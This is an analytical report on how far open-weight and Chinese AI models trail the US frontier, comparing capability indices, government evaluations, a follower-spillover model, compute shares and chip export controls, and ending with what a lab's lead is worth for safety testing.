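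Catch-up time is a forecast of how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 ECI points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed 5.3 months to close a 6.1-point gap.

Calendar lag and catch-up time are nearly equal here because the frontier had been improving about as fast as Moonshot's models. They differ more when a leading lab makes a sudden large gain. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The capability gap grew to 7.8 points and the catch-up time to 6.7 months, but the calendar lag grew by only three days.

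The calendar lag also depends on which models labs happen to have released. The closed frontier jumped from 150.2 (GPT-5 Pro, in October) to 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro), and K2.6 scored between the two. Its lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, but 6.4 months counting from GPT-5 Pro, the last record it beat. scaling01 reports both ends of this range. It also fits smooth trend lines to each country's models and measures the distance between the lines.

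A leading lab might prefer to know how long one of its models went unmatched. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no open-weight model in Epoch AI's table scored as high until Kimi K2.5, more than nine months later. But K2.5's calendar lag was under six months, because the first closed model to beat K2.5's score was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### How the scales work

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

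expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 scores 73 percent and one at 160 scores 88 percent. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out 413 days apart, so one point corresponded to about three weeks of progress at the frontier in that period.

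A percentage gap between two models' scores means little when the scale has no natural zero. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. SCSP's ECI scores for Fable 5 and Kimi K3, 163 and 158, also differ by 3 percent. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score, that difference would fall below 2 percent without any change in the models.

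Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, uses a simpler method. It runs about ten benchmarks and combines them into a score out of 100, using weights it chooses itself. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight. scaling01 objects that the index doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is, and considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability, which seems fair.

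Both kinds of score are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end is above GPT-5.4 Pro's score. That overlap exaggerates the doubt about which model is better, because much of the error affects both models' scores. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and compares the two models within each resample.

Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of resamples. By this lenient rule, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind between January and May 2026. Requiring an open-weight model's score to be strictly higher would have raised the average to six months. The rule also tends to favour models with few published results, because their scores are more uncertain and a tie is therefore more likely.

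Scores can change a lot when Epoch AI refits the index. In its October 2025 table, Kimi K2 scored 134.8, about 15 points below GPT-5. In the 2026 table it scores 140.6, about nine points below, though neither model had changed. The revision equals around four months of progress at the rate above, which is as long as the average lag.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, is a good test of the methods because several people have measured its lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it equalled Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 was about level with two American models that were two months old. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months.

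The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI (2026) compared V4 with American models in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that it performed similarly to GPT-5. Like Epoch AI, CAISI used item response theory, but it estimated the difficulty of each individual task and gave the five areas equal weight.

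On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The gap varied widely across tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 100 |
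| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

The mathematics test can no longer separate the two models because both get nearly everything right. Its results alone would suggest that DeepSeek had practically caught up.

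The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. There are still reasons to trust the individual results. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond before relying on its set-up. The weighting is easier to dispute, because cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total and DeepSeek V4 did especially badly at it.

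CAISI found a shorter lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. yaroslavvb puts the same model's lag at 3.4 months.

Measures of the gap differed most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after K3's launch that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so on that test it was more than seven months behind.

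For general ability, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The official *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, where K3 was well below the best American models. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

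### The estimates side by side

Another comparison, from spring 2026, measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score, such as 60 percent, on each of 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen.

| Source | Models compared | Period | Method | Lag in months |
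|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with best overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, daily average | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed | January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | 4 (6 if scores must match) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American | Since 2023 | ECI, average | 7 |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight with closed | Spring 2026 | Time to pass the same score | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
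| yaroslavvb | Open-weight with closed | December 2024 to June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, on release | 9.8 at the widest, 2.2 at the narrowest, 3.4 latest |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American | April 2026 | Public and private tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American | June 2026 | Public and private tests | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
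| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American | July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |

The most defensible estimate is probably that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 lagged by five or six months in general ability. The lag was shorter for popular kinds of coding and longer for unfamiliar problems.

Ahmed (2026) gave a higher figure in late November, writing in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, with export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them. This is a possible future lag, so it should not go on a chart next to measured lags.

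### Release days and ordinary days

yaroslavvb measures each open-weight model on the day it comes out, when it is as close to the frontier as it will ever be. Until a better open-weight model replaces it, its lag grows by a day every day. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the waiting. If a new open-weight leader appeared every two months, always three months behind on release, Epoch AI's method would give an average of four months.

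Rankings go out of date even faster. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). One company can fill several places with versions of the same model, so a fall of six places is less serious than it sounds.

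### Open models and Chinese models

People often use figures for open-weight models and Chinese models interchangeably. That works reasonably well for early 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best Chinese models were mostly open, but badly for earlier years. In July 2024, for example, the best open-weight model on the ECI was Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored 129.1, while Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 125.7.

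Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese models. These averages differ partly because Meta kept the open-weight lag short while Chinese labs were still far behind. The two groups' lags may diverge again now that Meta and Amazon have released large open-weight models.

Estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In yaroslavvb's series, it peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then falls. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around R1's release, one month after V3, and has grown since. SCSP's ECI chart also shows the shortest lag around R1's release.

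The ten-month peak in yaroslavvb's series looks doubtful because it comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which V3 beats by six points on the ECI. In Epoch AI's table, the first closed models to reach V3's level were the o1 previews of September 2024, which puts V3 three and a half months behind. Artificial Analysis designed the current version of its index around today's hardest tasks, and older models score so low on them that small differences can change their ranking. yaroslavvb gives the same warning about models from 2023. The claim that open-weight models have narrowed the gap from ten months to two or three depends heavily on this one comparison.

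### Tests that followers train for

A lab can raise its model's score on a benchmark without improving the model much at anything else, by training it on similar tasks or by letting the questions get into its training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on two programming tests are consistent with some of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that developers have used for years, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81, a gap of six points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 42 and 78, a gap of 36 points.

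PortBench may be harder, and V4 also did badly on hacking challenges that anyone can download, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Private tests also have biases that would make followers look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models badly. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath.

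The measured lag also depends on how the tests are set up. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have measured a longer lag.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Chinese labs can keep up on the Artificial Analysis index as long as they can build training tasks that resemble its tests. Lambert presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, since they want to appear close behind, but considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their progress to this focus. American labs can have the same problem. Google's Gemini 3 had superb scores, yet few people were using it for agent work, where most of the new demand was.

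Lambert estimates that the subjects benchmarks cover change every 12 to 18 months. They have moved from chat and simple mathematics to complex coding, and the leading labs are now pushing into law, accounting and health care, where there are hardly any good tests yet. A follower can therefore narrow the gap on the established benchmarks while falling further behind in these newer areas.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long texts, hacking, biology or chemistry. These results support the claim that K3 was competitive at coding, but not that it was the better model overall.

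### Models the public can't use

All these estimates compare released models, and the leading labs have better ones in-house. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using it since 24 February. Anthropic scores it on a separate version of the ECI, and scaling01 converts that score to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a range of 158 to 166.

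Including Mythos Preview would have widened K2.6's capability gap on its release day from 6.1 points to 9.4, but it would not have changed the calendar lag, because K2.6 was still at the level of models from the previous autumn. A hidden model mainly affects the catch-up time. On their July trend, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, nearly eight months after K3 came out, although K3's calendar lag was only about five months. On its own trend, Moonshot would reach 161 in December 2026. The forecast is rough, since the choice of trend line moves it by two and a half months.

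A lab's delay before release can also distort the calendar lag. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5 matched it nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement, although OpenAI may have improved o3 in between. Followers also hold back finished models, so only the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's distorts the lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American labs might add about a month to the true lag.

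In July, scaling01 also guessed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if it were on the market. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, the same month K3 ranked ninth. It is still unclear how much of K3's drop was due to models that already existed when K3 came out.

### Lags among the leaders

The same method works for any lab. For each of six models released between February and April 2026, the table lists the earliest model from any lab that had scored at least as high, using Epoch AI's scores.

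| Model (lab) | Release | ECI | Earliest model at that level | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 17 February | 154.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | 20 April | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 195 |
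| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 243 |

The American labs were within about two months of the frontier, and the Chinese labs were five to eight months behind it. A small difference in score can change these figures by months. Alibaba's model scored 0.05 points below GPT-5 Pro and 0.16 above GPT-5. If it had scored slightly lower, its lag would have been measured from August and would have been two months longer.

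The lead on the ECI changes quickly. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google regained it on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro and held it for 14 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so it is more accurate to call the two labs level that December.

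Rankings on the Artificial Analysis index were just as unsettled this autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, nine points above Google's previous model, though only selected users could try it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, scaling01 had found that Google was already behind the Chinese labs on this index and that Google's trend looked poor. One release overturned that, which is a good reason to be careful with scaling01's other projection from the index, that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

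When labs are this close together, their order can depend on whether restricted models count. Counting only models the public could buy, Anthropic was eight weeks behind the frontier in mid-April. With the restricted Mythos Preview included, it was about three points ahead of every other lab, if scaling01's estimate for that model is right.

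## Why followers stay close without overtaking

Over several generations of models, labs with a fraction of the leaders' chips have neither fallen further behind every year nor drawn level by copying. A simple model shows how their lag can settle at a few months.

### A model with one leader and one follower

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built the model to study agreements to pause AI development. The follower moves forward in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Spillover from the leader adds a fraction, d, of whatever gap remains:

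follower's speed = a + d × gap

Suppose the leader moves at a constant speed v, faster than a. While the gap is small, the follower has little to learn from the leader and loses ground. As the gap widens, it has more to learn and speeds up. The gap stops changing when both labs move at the same speed:

v = a + d × gap, so gap = (v − a) ÷ d

The leader covers v each month, so dividing the gap by v gives the calendar lag in months:

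lag = (1 − a/v) ÷ d

If the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month (d = 0.1), the lag settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 months. If the leader hides its work better and halves d, the lag grows to 10 months. If d stays at 0.1 but a chip shortage cuts the follower's own research to a quarter of the leader's speed, the lag grows to 7.5 months. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured d directly.

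The formula also explains why followers don't overtake. When a follower catches up, the gap is zero and spillover stops. The follower then moves at speed a, which is lower than the leader's speed, so it falls behind again. To get ahead and stay there, it needs faster research of its own.

If the leader stops, the follower in the first example needs 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 months, to catch up. That is longer than its five-month lag because spillover shrinks as the gap closes, slowing the follower to about half its original speed by the end. In general, a follower whose lag has settled needs ln(v/a) ÷ d months to catch up.

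Very different followers can have the same lag. In the table, all three start five months behind.

| Own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Share of the gap picked up each month | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Lag if own research halves | Lag if spillover halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 10.1 months | 5.6 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 10% | 6.9 months | 7.5 months | 10 months |
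| 80% | 4% | 5.6 months | 15 months | 10 months |

A chip shortage that halved a follower's own research would barely affect the first follower but would triple the third one's lag. So a measured lag of five months is not enough to predict how export controls would change that lag.

To separate the follower's own research from spillover, Gan also needed the catch-up time. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. Gan assumed a six-month lag and used a fuller version of the model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research. This gave a d of 10.6 percent a month, with spillover supplying 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. In the simple version, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. The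 result therefore depends heavily on a guess about the catch-up time, which nobody has observed because no leader has stopped.

The model also simplifies how labs learn from each other. A follower needs time to absorb a new method and chips to train with it, so a chip shortage would reduce spillover as well as the follower's own research. The model also leaves out what leaders learn from followers.

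### Do labs catch up faster where they are further behind?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this pattern in ratings from LM Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They compared each developer's gap to its best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with its improvement at the next release. Each additional ten points of gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers they tested.

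That does not necessarily measure spillover. A developer's own weakness in a category predicted its gains, but Raman and colleagues found no sign that an unusually strong rival predicted them too. Labs may find it easier to improve where they are weak. That would still help keep followers close, but cutting them off from the leader would do less to stop them from catching up.

Raman and colleagues also found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66 percent. This could mean that followers are catching up, or that voters find it harder to tell good answers apart.

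Scores with a maximum are even more likely to converge. Suppose the leader scores 90 percent on a test and the follower 80, and later they score 99 and 98. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a ceiling, two labs eventually get almost the same score, even if one lab's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap can last forever.

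Different measures matter to different customers. In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, one engineer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, while another wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. The first engineer will care less and less which lab made the model, but the second will keep noticing the difference.

Measuring the lag in calendar time avoids part of this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change when the leader reached a given level.

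### How much of the frontier is compute

If most of a leading model's ability came from secret methods, a follower could catch up by learning them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate methods from compute. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fitted this equation, in which y is a model's score after a correction for guessing:

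ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds), which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect measures whatever one company does better than others. Either effect can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result. The effect for the latest period was 0.69, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

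Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. The share was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. The score rose by less than they estimate this growth would have produced, because GPT-4.5 did worse than would be expected from its compute and developer.

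Methods matter much more for smaller models. Some developers got results that others would have needed 61 times more compute to match. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of about 15 percent fell 50-fold. This fits what followers have found, which is that they can often match an older model cheaply but have a much harder time matching the newest one.

The developer effects include the effect of training on other models' outputs, though, so they don't cleanly measure secret methods. Microsoft, which had one of the largest effects at 60.5-fold, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The 50-fold fall also ends with a model that Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's predictions. The total doesn't appear to include the compute for the larger model.

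The estimates for the leading closed labs are too imprecise to be useful. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is equivalent to about ten times as much compute, but the margin of error includes no advantage. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of the compute used for GPT-4.5 and other closed models, although compute remained the dominant factor when they left those models out.

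The study's biggest limitation is that it ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, so it misses the methods that have changed the frontier most since then. It also relies on a single exam, apart from a check on competition mathematics that gave similar results. It is good evidence that a follower without much compute would have struggled to lead in 2024, but weaker evidence about 2026.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

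Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that followers probably can't make up for a disadvantage that large. They could try to invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. But a method that helps both sides equally doesn't offset the disadvantage, so Ho asks which of these would help followers more than leaders.

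A shortage of chips encourages invention, because a small lab has to be economical and loses less money than a large one if a risky training run fails. Ho still expects rich labs to invent more, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Ho's examples are scaling laws and reasoning models, which OpenAI and Google developed.

That history doesn't prove that the inventions needed so much compute, as Ho acknowledges. DeepSeek came up with latent attention on a much smaller budget. Nobody outside the closed labs knows how many equally good ideas those labs have had since they stopped publishing. Ho gets some support from Mertens and colleagues, who put DeepSeek's efficiency at only 2.3 times that of small developers, below their estimates for Google and Alibaba. But their data doesn't include R1, and the margins of error are wide.

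Ho's objection to replication is that rich labs can copy too, and that a follower needs time to use what it learns. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need a three-month training run to apply it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

I think this understates how much followers gain from replication.

Followers can learn more from the leader than the leader can from them, and customers of closed labs can see many of those labs' results. Followers can also adopt a post-training method such as GRPO without a new pre-training run. But followers publish far more than leaders do, which gives leaders more to copy, so replication may not favour followers by much.

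Ho considers distillation the most promising of the three. Epoch AI estimates several-fold savings from distillation, but a large lab distilling a rival's closed model might save less.

Several modest savings in compute could in principle multiply into a tenfold one. If replication halved the compute a follower needed and distillation cut the remainder to a fifth, the follower would need only a tenth as much. In practice, savings often overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute saved by several improvements to language models, one at a time. Multiplying these savings together gave an expected saving of 21.7-fold, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

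Even if Ho is right, a follower with a tenth of the compute need not be years behind. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues' shared progress works out at very roughly 3.4-fold a year. Together, these equal a fourteenfold increase in compute each year. At that rate, the frontier advances by a factor of ten in ten or eleven months, and by a factor of three in five months.

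So a tenfold disadvantage would put a follower ten or eleven months behind, and if distillation and copying reduced the disadvantage to threefold, the follower would be five months behind. That is close to the measured lag. The match could be a coincidence, because every input is uncertain and Ho's tenfold figure is for total spending on compute, while the growth rate is for training runs. But the calculation shows how a large, lasting difference in compute can produce a lag of only months.

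It also suggests that if the ratio between the labs' compute stays about the same, the lag should too. Ho thinks, with little confidence, that this has happened between American and Chinese labs.

### Chip supply and export controls

November's US rule on remote computing could change that ratio. It requires a licence when a Chinese-owned company gets access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training DeepSeek's V3, a small model by current standards, would have taken five months on 750 chips. The rule can also apply to a data centre's existing chips if it starts using them for such a customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

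Estimates of how much Chinese labs depend on foreign data centres are fairly close. An analyst at Hutong Research told The Straits Times that these centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power (*Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter and smuggled chips another fifth (Hindustan Times, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

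Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

At a fourteenfold annual rate of progress, losing 30 percent of its compute would set a lab back by only about a month and a half. A follower would lose more ground, about six months, if its compute stayed the same for a year while the leaders' grew 4.1-fold, even if it kept up with every improvement in methods. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the overseas computing power available to Chinese companies to nearly triple in 2027.

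The effect would also vary by company. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips and have other income, while Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent chips from competitors. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and warned that a future model will take longer to develop.

Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The Straits Times reports that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

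The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But a higher market share doesn't necessarily mean more computing power, because domestic companies' share would also rise if imports collapsed and they made no more chips than before.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, should be a better test of whether Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs. DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 arrives on time and is about as far behind the frontier as V4 was, the chips will have proved good enough, though there may still be too few of them for everyone.

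Beijing could ease the shortage by letting in about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips from Hong Kong. It has withheld approval to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. An H200 does raw arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the shipment would equal about a fifth of China's supply, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies may also find middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

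American labs can't get enough chips either, according to CNAS (2026), although five big technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. If factories or power supplies held back the leaders more than the followers, the lag would shrink.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A follower can also know exactly how a method works and still benefit less from it than the leader does. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000-fold more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements on small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding estimates from other studies.

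They attribute most of the difference to scale. They found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

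If future methods behave the same way, spillovers will help rich labs more than poor ones. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3, and most of the other improvements tested helped about equally at every size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considered whether progress is faster at larger scales and found too little data to tell.

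A follower would be worse off if the next big advance worked only in training runs it couldn't afford, because neither a paper nor a leak would help much. Reasoning was a recent advance that didn't need such runs, since DeepSeek's distilled models gained a great deal from it with very little compute.

### Leaders' unreleased models

Leading labs can use their best models for research before anyone else has them. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the company released Fable 5, its first public model of that class. If such models speed up research, each week of private use adds to the lab's lead.

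Anthropic published some evidence of this in June. Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. gentic.news reports that in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much.

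Four times the output does not mean four times the progress, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and more code doesn't help much if experiments are waiting for chips. The same Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*, also gives results for CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. AI systems went from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect scores 15 months later. Followers could use such systems to check published methods.

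The lag depends on how much more the leader's private models help with research than the models a follower can buy or download. In the simple model, if AI doubles the speed of both labs' own research and d stays at 0.1, a five-month lag stays at five months. If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows to 7.5 months and the gap in capability triples, because the lag is 1.5 times as long and each month of it represents twice as much progress.

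In this model, the lag can't exceed 1 ÷ d, or ten months, however fast the leader becomes. That limit holds only while the follower keeps picking up a tenth of the gap each month. A leader that kept its best models private for longer would probably lower d, because rivals would have less to study and distil, but it would also lose the revenue from selling those models during that time.

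## What a lead of a few months is good for

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can, in principle, test a new model for longer or stop to fix a problem without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strategy partly on these grounds. He calls the strategy a "race to the top" and says it works only if Anthropic is at the frontier.

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not put them on general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

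A lead can improve safety in this way only if the lab knows how far ahead it is and is willing to spend the time. The time must also be long enough for useful work, and rivals must not speed up when they see a chance to catch the leader.

### How big the lead is

Labs know their own unreleased models but can only guess at their rivals', and the guesses have been poor. According to *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (Chan, 2026), many people thought before Kimi K3 came out that China would need months, or more than a year, to reach Mythos's level. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

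OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it did so without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. In November, OpenAI published figures on its pre-training progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If every lab published such figures, each could better judge whether it could slow down without falling behind.

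The size of a lab's lead also depends on the rival. The big American labs are five or six months ahead of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but usually within about two months of one another. If Anthropic stopped for five months, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before Moonshot did. American labs could therefore use most of their lead over China only by slowing down together. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government make them do so, starting with a temporary pause that also covers models used only inside the labs.

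### Whether labs spend it

A lab that holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, mainly loses sales, since its own researchers can still use the model. Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice because it holds up the next model.

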